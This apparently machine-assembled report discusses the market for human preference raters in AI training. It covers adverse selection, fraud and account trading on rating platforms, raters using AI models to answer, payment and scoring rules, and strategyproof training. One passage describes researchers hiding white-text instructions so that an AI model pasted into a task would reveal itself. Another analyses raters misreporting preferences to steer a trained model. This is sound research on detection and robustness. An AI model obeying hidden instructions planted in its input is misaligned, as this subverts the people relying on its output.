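With equal numbers of experts and novices, the average hour is worth $70, less than the $80 needed to keep the experts, so they leave. The remaining hours are worth $20 each, and the wage falls to match. A buyer could bring the experts back by paying $80, but would lose $10 on the average hour.

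Akerlof's example had a continuous range of quality. To apply it to raters, suppose the lowest wages they will accept are spread evenly from $0 to $100 an hour, and an hour of each rater's work is worth 1.5 times that rater's minimum. At a wage of $100 everyone works, but the average hour is worth only $75. If the wage is cut to $75, the best quarter of raters leave, and the average value of an hour falls to about $56. Each further cut drives out the best remaining raters until nobody works, even though every rater was worth hiring.

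A market maker loses to the people who know more, but the buyer in Akerlof's market ends up with the people who know less.

The wage also affects who applies. At $80, an expert earns no more than their minimum, while a novice who gets in earns $65 above theirs. Novices therefore have more to gain from applying, and if enough of them apply, the expert share could fall below 60%. Vetting can prevent this. If only 20% of applicants are experts, the average hour is worth $40. A test that 96% of experts and 5% of novices pass would raise the expert share to 83% and the value of the average hour to about $103, so the experts would stay.

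In Akerlof's mechanism, skilled raters quit because other people's poor work lowers the wage. Unqualified applicants, careless work and fraud all make labels worse, but they can occur even if no experts leave.

### The early argument about Mechanical Turk

In 2010 the computer scientist Panos Ipeirotis argued that Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anonymous workers do small tasks for pay, was a market for lemons. As Giberson (2011) summarised his argument, the site had no reputation system for workers, so employers could not tell good work from bad in advance. Pay reflected average effort and was too low to keep the best workers. Ipeirotis inferred this from the site's design rather than by counting workers who left, and the argument concerned effort more than knowledge.

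If low pay drives good workers away, higher pay should bring better work. Kingsley, Gray and Suri, in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, noted that the crowdsourcing literature had found otherwise, and they tried to explain why by looking at market frictions and unequal power. But a field experiment on Mechanical Turk by Hassairi found that higher pay improved work both by motivating workers and by attracting better ones. The second effect is the one relevant to Akerlof's argument, because it makes it more plausible that good workers leave when pay is low, though it doesn't show that a pay cut would drive them away.

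### Unqualified raters in an expert programme

Scale AI supplies human judgements to AI developers, and its "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to employ specialists to train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes internal documents about the programme that the magazine *Inc.* obtained. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes."

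A former manager who reviewed the work told *Inc.* that clients required certain degrees but that nobody checked them. The manager also recalled receiving a batch of 800 spammers, who spammed every task. Scale often paid for the spam because reviewers could not catch it all, and some people it banned came back by hiding their location. Supervisors were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text from ChatGPT.

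A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. If so, Scale, not Google, bore the cost of the spam. Either way, the documents and interviews describe unqualified people getting in, careless work and fraud, but not experts leaving because of low pay.

Some of Scale's memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. A company that can't tell who is skilled may instead select raters by something it can observe, such as nationality. A rule like this excludes a Kenyan physician along with the spammers, so the market loses a skilled rater who didn't choose to leave.

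Skilled raters can also go unused after a company has hired them. Casilli, in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, cites a year-long investigation by Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly credentialed "AI tutors" around the world were left idle while low-paid workers did the work instead. A company that knows who has the credentials and still chooses cheaper workers does not have Akerlof's information problem.

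### Accounts for sale

Even thorough vetting fails if the person who passes the test isn't the one who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts on Outlier, a rating platform owned by Scale, and on similar sites. Pay depends on the country where an account is registered, so a European or North American account is valuable to someone in Kenya or India.

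The reporters first posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome. A man with a Kenyan phone number began opening an Outlier account in Bartolome's name through a residential proxy, which made his traffic appear to come from a home in Spain. He said he set up ten such accounts a day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of Bartolome's ID. They then tried to buy an account from another dealer, who took $70, asked for $30 more, and then asked for another $50. They never received the account, so people who buy accounts also face sellers they can't check.

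In a second test, the reporters posed as a Romanian account holder and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people in Kenya discussed the offer. One said a Canadian account holder already paid him 50%, and another, a mathematics specialist, showed evidence of having worked on an Italian account. A third, who said he ran a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts and closes them when necessary.

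This fraud misrepresents the worker's identity, but not necessarily their skill. The mathematics specialist may have been better at the work than the Italian whose name was on the account. But the platform can no longer judge the worker's skill from the account's record, because that record may reflect someone else's work. If a physician who is right 90% of the time hands an account to someone who is right 60% of the time, a buyer who relies on the old record will give the new labels a weight of 2.20 instead of 0.41.

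Account trading also weakens the effect of higher pay. The dealer who kept the reporters' money had advertised an account paying $35 an hour. If the person doing the work received 40%, they would get $14 an hour and the account holder would get $21 without doing any of the work. A higher rate would make the account more valuable to trade, but much of the increase would never reach the rater.

Account sales could in principle trigger Akerlof's mechanism. In the earlier example, vetting left a pool that was 83% expert. If just over a quarter of those experts sold their accounts to novices, the expert share would fall below 60%, and the wage would be too low to keep the remaining experts. AlgorithmWatch's evidence shows that the trade exists but not what share of accounts it involves.

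### Answers written by AI

A rater can also pass the work to an AI model. The newest measurements of this come from surveys rather than preference rating. Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded participants' copying and pasting. They flagged people who both copied questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk.

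These figures are estimates, since the researchers could not confirm who had used AI. People who retyped an AI's answer would have been missed, and a few who were counted may have written their own answers in another program and pasted them in. The Mechanical Turk figure may also include people who were clicking at random, since about 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, which can indicate coordination. The gap between the platforms is still far too large to be chance. An earlier paper, *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025), compared seven survey studies and found significantly more AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022.

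Careless work and AI use often went together. Only 67% of the flagged participants passed a simple reading question, compared with 91% of the others, although current AI models answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of the answers were then of very low quality, such as "yes" to an open question.

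Buyers often rely on weak clues to detect AI-written text. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom admitted using AI to answer the survey. Of the 155, 100 had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, and 44 of those 100 had noticed AI-written text. Unusually fast work had alerted 28 of the 44, but Xu and Malkin's flagged participants were no faster than the others. After finding AI-written text, 57% of the 44 excluded it, while 14% kept at least some of it without special treatment.

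Raters who use AI models may be harder to catch when the task is to choose between two answers, because a choice takes one click and leaves no pasted text. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), raters chose the better of two AI-generated research plans. After one rater was caught using an AI model in a pilot, the researchers added warnings and hid instructions in white text, which an AI model would read if a rater pasted in the whole task. This single case doesn't show how common the practice is.

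A novice who consults a good model might become more accurate, so AI use doesn't always make labels worse. But raters who ask the same model will share its mistakes, like the laypeople who read the same misleading article. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the flagged answers were more alike in meaning than the others.

AI use also makes rating easier for people who know little. A novice who can rate with almost no effort will accept almost any wage and can run several accounts. This encourages more novices to enter without giving experts any reason to stay.

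### What experts are offered in 2026

Companies are recruiting experts on a large scale. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes a shift from routine labelling to professionals who review AI-generated work and demonstrate how they approach problems, often for $100 an hour or more. Mercor, one of the largest recruiters, has more than five million experts in its network, according to its chief executive in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). It raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November 2026. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026).

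Pay for work in the same field varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared the median hourly rates that platforms advertised on 4 December 2026, using 3,988 open roles that stated a rate.

| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 | 15 |
| Law | $141 | $20 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 | 17 |
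| Software and IT | $110 | $30 | 18 |

Part of the gap reflects the countries where platforms recruit, but the gap remains large among roles open to US residents. For those roles in law, medicine and finance combined, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 and Volga Partners advertised a median of $24.

If Akerlof's mechanism had driven experts out of the whole market, we would expect pay everywhere to have fallen towards what an hour of a novice's work is worth. The high advertised rates suggest that some buyers believe they can find experts and are willing to pay for them, but they don't show whether the people hired are experts or how much they earn. The low rates are harder to interpret, because a platform offering $37 for medical work may have lost its physicians or may have wanted only nursing students from the start.

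Companies also vary in how well they check applicants. For *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a job listed at $50 to $60 an hour, Mercor asks for a résumé, a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and a brief paid assessment. The assessment probably comes closest to testing the work itself.

Buyers can also judge a vendor by its results, even if they know nothing about individual raters. Lambert describes contracts in which vendors deliver labels weekly, and buyers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* reports that researchers at Meta considered Scale's data poor and preferred Surge and Mercor, even though Meta had invested billions in Scale. A vendor that wants repeat business therefore has a reason to find and keep experts. This partly provides the reputation system that Ipeirotis thought Mechanical Turk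 lacked, though for companies instead of workers. Another possible remedy is to offer contracts that lead experts and novices to choose different terms.

### Who leaves when pay falls

The closest thing to a direct test is Chen and Horton's Mechanical Turk experiment in *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?* Workers copied out three blurred paragraphs of Adam Smith, machine-translated into Dutch, for 10 cents per paragraph. Chen and Horton then offered some workers 10 cents for a fourth paragraph and others 3 cents. About 74% of those offered 10 cents accepted, compared with 41% of those offered 3 cents.

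Under Akerlof's model, the most accurate workers would be the first to refuse the lower rate. Workers who had made more errors were somewhat less likely to do a fourth paragraph at either rate, though not significantly so. There was also no clear evidence that the pay cut affected some kinds of worker more than others. But the comparison included only 40 people, so it could easily have missed a large difference. Copying text also requires no expertise, and an accurate copyist may have had no better-paid work to go to, whereas a physician usually does.

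Explanations that seemed reasonable largely removed the effect of the pay cut, while telling workers that the employer wanted to spend as little as possible increased refusals. When Chen and Horton showed workers the fourth paragraph with its 3-cent price, without asking whether they wanted to continue, all of them completed it. Workers can therefore leave after a pay cut out of resentment or habit, as well as because they have better offers elsewhere.

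The AI industry has since cut pay on a much larger scale. In November 2025, Business Insider reported that Mercor had ended a project for Meta called Musen and offered its contractors similar work on a project called Nova. Futurism's *Short Changed* reported that Musen had about 5,000 workers at its peak and that the base rate was $21 an hour for Musen and $16 for Nova, a cut of 24%. Mercor's head of communications called the contractors' claims "inaccurate", and Foody said the company had made clear that Musen was temporary, according to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. None of these reports compares the accuracy of the contractors who moved to Nova with the accuracy of those who refused.

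Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* also described raters who were unhappy about pay cuts, unpaid training and a shortage of work, and who were increasingly leaving Scale. It drew on internal correspondence and interviews with five current and former contractors. However, skilled raters may have been no more likely to leave than others.

To find out whether good raters are leaving, a researcher would have to follow individual raters, because a pool's overall accuracy can also fall when raters stay but take less care. Suppose 50 experts are right 90% of the time and 50 novices 60% of the time, so the pool's accuracy is 75%. If 40 of the experts leave after a pay cut, which is adverse selection, the pool's accuracy falls to 65%. It would also fall to 65% if everyone stayed but the experts took less care and were right only 70% of the time.

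A convincing study would first measure each rater's accuracy on questions with independently confirmed answers, since a score based on agreement with other raters could mark an expert as a poor rater. It would then cut pay for a random half of the raters, give everyone the same explanation, and record who left. Suppose 15% of raters would leave anyway, and the cut raises this to 35% among the less accurate and 45% among the more accurate. By the standard formula, the study would need about 570 raters in each of the four groups, or roughly 2,300 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Musen had more than twice that many raters at its peak.

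Even that result would show only that skilled raters leave when pay falls. To show that Akerlof's mechanism was responsible, the researcher would also need evidence that buyers lowered pay because they could not identify good work, not because demand had fallen or a project had ended.

Some companies already hold part of the data needed to answer this question. Scale's leaked files described individual contractors as "high quality" or suspected of "cheating", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The files also listed some people as "mistakenly banned", and a study would have to separate them from the raters who chose to leave.

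## What payment makes experts take part and report what they know?

A label buyer that is losing its experts can raise the hourly rate, but a higher rate attracts novices too. A good payment rule has to attract people who know the subject, get them to take care over each pair, and give them a reason to report what they think. In a market, profit does all three. People who know little about an asset lose money on average, research makes a trader's bets more profitable, and anyone who buys an asset they believe is overpriced expects to lose. But profit depends on settlement, the later event that reveals the asset's value. A rater on a flat fee is paid the same whatever happens later, so the buyer has to build a stake into the contract.

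### A contract that only an expert would accept

The expert from the last section will not work for less than $80 an hour, and the novice will not work for less than $15. The buyer offers $87 for an hour's rating, but pays only if the rater gets at least 8 of 10 hidden gold questions right. An expert who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time and expects to earn about $81. A novice who is right 60% of the time passes 17% of the time and expects to earn $14.55, just under the $15 minimum, so only the expert accepts.

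Economists call this screening. The buyer doesn't need to know who the experts are, because the terms lead people to sort themselves. When half the raters were experts, all the experts turned down a single wage. They would accept this contract, at an average cost of $81 for an hour worth $120.

The margin is thin, though. Below about $86 the expert refuses, and above about $90 the novice accepts. Small changes can therefore break the contract:

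| Terms | Expert expects | Novice expects | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $87 for 8 of 10 | $81 | $14.55 | Expert |
| Same, but the novice has one leaked answer | $81 | $20 | Both |
| $10 guaranteed, $77 more for 8 of 10 | $82 | $23 | Both |
| $10 guaranteed, $77 more for 16 of 20 | $84 | $14 | Expert |

The guaranteed $10 might come from a minimum wage law. A longer test deters the novice in that case, but if the law guarantees $15, the novice will accept whatever the test is.

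Risk aversion can also make experts refuse, because even a good expert would earn nothing for about one hour in 14. If an expert's satisfaction grows with the square root of pay, the offer is worth the same to them as a guaranteed $75, and they refuse it. Raising the payment to $93 would persuade them to accept, but a novice who doesn't mind risk would then expect $15.56 and accept too.

Finally, novices have to know they are novices. A novice who wrongly believes they are right 80% of the time expects to earn $59 and takes the job. The buyer will usually owe this person nothing but has to discard their labels.

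### Paying for care

Screening selects raters but doesn't determine how hard they work. Liu, Wang and colleagues model effort with a contract in which the rater chooses ν, the share of pairs to judge carefully, and flips a coin for the rest. The rater's satisfaction is G(w) − E(ν), where w is the pay, G is the value the rater puts on it, and E is the burden of the effort. Each extra dollar adds less to G than the last, which makes the rater risk-averse, and each equal increase in ν adds at least as much to E as the last. The buyer gains μ(ν) − w, where μ is the value of careful labels.

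If the buyer could see ν, it would pay a fixed wage just high enough to make the best level of care worthwhile. Since it can't, it checks n labels and bases pay on the results. Each check passes with probability (1 + cν)/2, where c measures how informative the check is. In the section before last, c was 0.41 when an expert checked labels on the Ramaphosa pair and 0.98 when the rater judged the same pair twice. Luck in the checks makes pay uncertain, and a risk-averse rater wants compensation for that. The shortfall is how much worse off the buyer is than if it could see ν.

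The researchers compared two simple contracts:

- **Binary.** The rater gets a base salary, plus a bonus for passing a test based on the checks. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(I n log n).
- **Linear.** Pay rises in proportion to the share of checks passed. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/(I n).

Here I is the Fisher information in one check, c²/(1 − c²ν²), at the best level of care. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 cuts the linear contract's shortfall about 100-fold, but the binary contract's only about 14-fold. No contract can improve on the 1/n rate, though another might reduce the shortfall by a constant factor.

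A bonus does worse because raters can trim their effort towards the pass mark. Suppose the bonus requires 85 matches on 100 repeated pairs. A rater who is careful on 90% of pairs almost always passes, so being careful on the rest earns almost nothing. At 80%, the rater still passes about 93% of the time. Adding checks reduces the role of luck but also lets raters work closer to the mark, so the risk of missing the bonus falls slowly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* derives the same rate for a broad class of tests. An earlier analysis by Frick and colleagues favoured bonuses, with a shortfall that shrinks exponentially, but people in their model chose from a short list of effort levels, so they could not reduce their effort slightly.

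Better checks help more under a linear contract. If the best level of care is 80%, each self-consistency check on a repeated pair contains about 13 times as much information as an expert's check on a pair like the Ramaphosa one. A linear contract would therefore need about 1,300 expert checks to match 100 self-consistency checks.

If raters don't mind risk, a linear contract has no shortfall, even with a single check, but it may require a negative base salary. Suppose the effort costs $25 × ν² an hour, the best ν is 0.8, and the rater could earn $50 elsewhere. With self-consistency checks, the rater would have to pay about $7 to start and would then earn about $82 times the share of checks passed. With the less informative expert checks, the entry payment would be about $64, which few platforms could ask for and few raters would agree to pay.

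The model leaves out expertise. In it, a rater can reach any ν by trying harder, but a layperson cannot gain a physician's knowledge by putting more effort into a rating task. A linear contract based on self-consistency would pay a layperson who always prefers the fluent medical answer as much as it would pay a careful physician.

Basing pay on gold questions with outside answers would help, but the contract that best motivates effort is then poor at screening out novices. If the buyer pays $8.90 for each of ten gold questions answered correctly, the expert expects about $80 and the novice about $53, so both accept. To keep the novice out with a linear contract, the buyer would have to pay about $21.70 per correct answer and charge each rater $115 at the start. A pass mark separates experts from novices more sharply, because a modest difference in accuracy produces a large difference in the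 chance of passing. A buyer who needs both to screen raters and to motivate effort might use a pass mark to admit them and a linear bonus afterwards.

### Paying for honest probabilities

A label shows which answer a rater prefers but not how sure they are. A buyer could ask for a probability and pay according to a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives raters their highest expected score when they report the probability they believe. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, list the three best-known rules. If g is the probability that the rater gave to what turned out to be true, and Σg² is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities they gave, the scores are:

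- **Quadratic:** 2g − Σg²
- **Spherical:** g/√(Σg²)
- **Logarithmic:** ln g

Suppose a rater is 70% sure that answer B is better. The table shows the score they expect from three possible reports.

| Reported probability | Quadratic | Spherical | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.76 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.73 | −0.76 |

Raters get their highest expected score under all three rules by reporting what they believe. The rules also reward knowledge. A rater who is correctly 90% sure expects a logarithmic score of −0.33, while one who is guessing between two answers and reports 50% gets −0.69. Hanson's market scoring rule, described earlier, pays each trader in turn for improving the logarithmic score of the current price.

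A proper scoring rule can still give too little reward for effort. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes work by Hartline and colleagues on students grading each other's work. Under one scoring rule, a student who gave everyone 80% could earn an accuracy score of 96% without reading anything. The researchers therefore looked for rules that maximise the difference in reward between careful and lazy grading.

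### Letting past success decide who counts

Scoring rules pay raters but leave the buyer to decide how much weight to give each rater. If raters bet with points they carry from one question to the next, their winnings can set the weights. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what happens when everyone follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's wealth. If a bettor believes an event has probability p and the market price pₘ is lower, they stake a fraction (p − pₘ)/(1 − pₘ) of their wealth on it. If the price is higher than p, they bet against the event in a similar way.

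The price at which the bets balance is the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by how many points each person has. Suppose a physician and a layperson have equal points. The physician gives the doctor's reply about lung surgery a 90% chance of being the better answer and the layperson gives it 40%, so the price is 0.65. If later evidence favours the doctor's reply, each person's points are multiplied by the probability they gave it, divided by the price. The physician's share rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.9/0.65, or 69%. If both give the same probabilities on the next question, the price will be 0.75.

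This is Bayes' rule, with each person's share of wealth in place of the probability that they are the one to believe. Suppose that on ten questions the physician is always 90% sure and is right nine times, while the layperson is always 60% sure and is right six times. The physician then has about 32 times as many points as the layperson, although nobody has estimated how accurate either one is.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved that, for any sequence of outcomes, the price's total loss under the logarithmic score exceeds any bettor's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the share of the wealth that bettor began with. With 100 equally funded raters, the price's total loss is therefore at most 4.6 points more than the best rater's, however many questions they bet on.

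A market that finds the best rater may still fail to combine what several raters know. If two raters with independent evidence are each 90% sure, a Kelly market's price is 0.9, but adding their log-odds gives odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 0.99. The bettors in this model also take the price as given and don't learn from it.

A rater who doubts their own judgement can stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, which is equivalent to moving their belief towards the market's. The price then weights people by confidence as well as wealth. In a simulation of 100 bettors who staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price closely followed the frequency of past events when each event counted 4% less than the one after it. Discounting older events makes the price noisier, but it could help when questions change and old records become less relevant.

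The physician in the example staked 71% of their points on one pair. Raters would probably accept swings that large in their points more readily than in their pay. The larger obstacle is that raters can win or lose points only when someone learns which answer was better.

### Scoring raters against each other

Without settlement, a buyer can compare a rater's report only with other people's reports. Paying for agreement punishes honest dissent. Miller and colleagues give an example that applies readily to AI answers. An answer is equally likely to be strong or weak. A rater gets a good impression of a strong answer 85% of the time and of a weak one 45% of the time. A rater who gets a bad impression should still expect a 54% chance that another rater will report a good one. If the buyer pays for agreement, the first rater will therefore report a good impression too.

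Peer prediction, which pays for a report by how well it helps to predict other people's reports, removes this incentive. The buyer converts the rater's report into a forecast of another rater's report and scores it with a proper scoring rule. A report of "bad" becomes a forecast that the other rater will say "good" with probability 54%, and a report of "good" becomes a forecast of 71%. For someone with a bad impression, the expected logarithmic scores are

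- honest "bad": 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69
- false "good": 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

so honesty pays, as long as the other rater is honest. The rater doesn't have to calculate anything but does have to trust the buyer's figures.

These scores can also motivate effort, but only if large sums depend on them. A rater who says "good" without reading the answer expects a score of −0.656, and one who reads it and reports honestly expects −0.632. If reading takes effort worth $1, the buyer has to pay about $41 for each point of score to make reading worthwhile. A rater who said "good" would then earn $37 more if the other rater agreed than if they didn't. Averaging over many answers would reduce this risk but not remove it.

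The best-known weakness of peer prediction is that honesty isn't the only equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour. If every rater says "good" without reading the answers, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is much better than the −0.63 they would get by being honest. This pattern is stable because no rater gains by being the only one to read the answers.

*Aggregation* describes a remedy by Kong and Schoenebeck, who pay for mutual information, a measure of how much one rater's reports reveal about another's across many questions. A rater whose reports never vary earns nothing, because those reports reveal nothing about anyone else's. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed bonuses and penalties specifically for comparisons. Each rater judges one pair, and the method relies on preferences being reasonably consistent, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C,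 A beats C at least as reliably. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and it pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters behave alike.

Neither remedy seems likely to stop raters from coordinating on something they can see at a glance, since the theory assumes that raters have no such shortcut. If everyone chooses the longer answer, their reports match one another perfectly while still varying from pair to pair.

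Paying raters for agreement can also penalize experts when most of the pool are laypeople. Suppose physicians pick the sounder medical answer 90% of the time and laypeople 40%, as in the first section, with independent errors. A physician agrees with a random layperson on 42% of pairs, while two laypeople agree on 52%. The physician would therefore earn less, and could raise their rate of agreement to 58% by always reporting the opposite of what they believe. Miller and colleagues' basic method avoids this only because it assumes that all raters form impressions in the same way.

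Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to pay people who expect to be in the minority. The highest scores go to "surprisingly popular" answers, which more people give than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of people correctly say that Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania, and the group predicted 20%. Those people score ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, while those who say it is the capital score ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* points out that this method has an advantage over prediction markets because nobody has to learn the truth later.

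*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* provides some experimental support for the idea that payment can discourage people from claiming knowledge they lack. Participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented items, and participants whose pay depended on it made fewer such claims. Pretending to know things is close to what an unqualified rater does, though recognising a name is much easier than judging a medical answer.

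Newer methods address risk aversion. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, observe that the usual methods give honest raters the highest score on average, which is enough only for people whose satisfaction rises in proportion to their score. They propose that honesty should give a better chance of exceeding any given score, so that everyone who prefers higher scores would choose it. No earlier method achieved this without strong assumptions, but theirs does for reports with two possible values. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, proved a similar result for rankings in a broad class of models. Their method scores each rater by how many pairs of items they put in the same order as one randomly chosen peer, and it allows raters to differ.

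Researchers have also used peer prediction to evaluate and train AI models, as in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026). According to *Aggregation*, simpler checks such as gold questions are often more practical for human preference data. Peer prediction needs either shared beliefs or a lot of data, and raters who don't understand a complicated payment rule may not respond to it as the theory predicts.

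### Raters who want to steer the model

A rater who mislabels pairs to influence a model usually loses nothing, whereas a trader who pushes a price away from an asset's true value can expect to lose money to those who trade against them. The rater may also care more about how the model behaves than about the fee.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters of this kind. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. The paper uses an example with two raters to show that existing methods are not strategyproof. The first rater cares only about, say, brevity, and the second only about accuracy. One answer scores ½ on each quality, and another scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on accuracy. If both raters are honest, the first answer wins, with a total value of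 1 against ¾. But if the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like brevity, the two reports on accuracy cancel out and the second answer wins. The first rater's satisfaction rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0.

In the worst case, a single rater who misreports strategically can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. But Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by misreporting, will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction. Their proof treats training as an election. A classic theorem about voting shows that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one voter or always choose between the same two options, and either kind of rule can leave nearly everyone unhappy.

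Their own method makes lying almost, but not completely, useless. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each quality of an answer. It then chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic median consistent with the data. Exaggeration has little effect on a median. If five raters value brevity at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the last can claim 100 and the median is still 3.

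If n is the number of labels per rater and d the number of qualities, a rater can gain from lying by at most an amount proportional to √(d/n). Four times as many labels would halve it. The loss in total satisfaction, compared with the best possible model, is at most on the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. A buyer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in all, to keep the second term constant.

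The guarantees also require that each rater's labels cover a wide range of possible models, and that training can adjust every quality independently. Independent adjustment may not be possible with real answers, since making a medical answer more accurate can make it longer. The method also gives every rater the same influence. With nine laypeople and one physician, the median will be close to what laypeople want, and the physician's extra knowledge will have little effect. This is reasonable if raters have authority over the model, in Coyne's sense, but not if their judgements are evidence about medicine. A buyer who gives experts more weight to learn facts also gives them more power to steer the model.

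### Raters who choose what to judge

Many platforms let raters skip pairs. This can improve labels if the payment encourages people to skip what they don't know. Suppose a rater knows the answer to 60% of pairs, and the buyer pays $1 for a correct label and deducts $1 for a wrong one. Guessing earns nothing on average, so a rater who dislikes risk will skip the other 40%. All of their labels will then be correct, instead of the 80% they would get right if they guessed on the rest. A flat fee per label gives raters a reason to skip slow pairs instead, which may be the ones where expertise matters most.

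Skipping also changes whose preferences the labels represent. Suppose 100 people see two answers. Sixty slightly prefer A, and 25% of them respond. Forty strongly prefer B, and 90% of them respond. The buyer receives 15 labels for A and 36 for B, and concludes that 71% of people prefer B when only 40% do.

Xie (2026), in *When Trade Produces Knowledge*, analyses the same difficulty in a market where software agents set prices and buy. Nobody learns how good a product is unless it sells, and it sells only if the seller's estimate of its value isn't too far above the buyer's. The products that sell are typical if both sides have equally precise information, and a biased sample otherwise. When the seller's information is four times as precise as the buyer's, Xie's formula can put the average quality of products that sell about a third of a standard deviation below the average for all products.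 When the buyer is better informed, the bias is upward.

A learner that ignores this becomes more confident with every sale but stays wrong. It can correct the bias by accounting for the trading rule, if its model of the market is right. Applying this to raters is an analogy, but the correction is similar. If the buyer of the 51 labels knew the response rates, it could divide 15 by 0.25 and 36 by 0.9 to recover the true split of 60 to 40.

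To find those rates, the buyer has to record which pairs raters skip and require them to judge some randomly assigned pairs. The assigned pairs would also protect the buyer's estimates of accuracy, because raters may otherwise choose only the subjects they know.

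## Is disagreement among raters a difference in knowledge?

The weights, tests and payments described so far mostly rest on four assumptions from the market model: one answer in each pair is truly better, errors are noise that averages out, raters make errors independently, and some people reliably know more than others. Studies of why raters disagree support each assumption for some tasks and contradict it for others.

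### Is there one right answer?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair of chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference.

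The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset, and three of them then labelled 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes. These were the most common:

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
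| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Handling of a safety concern | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

With samples this small, any of these percentages could easily be off by ten points. But most of the causes of disagreement have little to do with knowledge. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and knowing about jewellery would not tell a rater which length was correct. Expertise would mainly help with disputes about errors. The true share of those disputes may be higher, because when two answers differ in length, one may also contain an error that neither the raters nor the researchers noticed.

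Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every rater's label instead of only the majority's. Models that predicted a range of scores for each answer were better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Given one of each, they were 16 percentage points more likely to identify the disputed pair.

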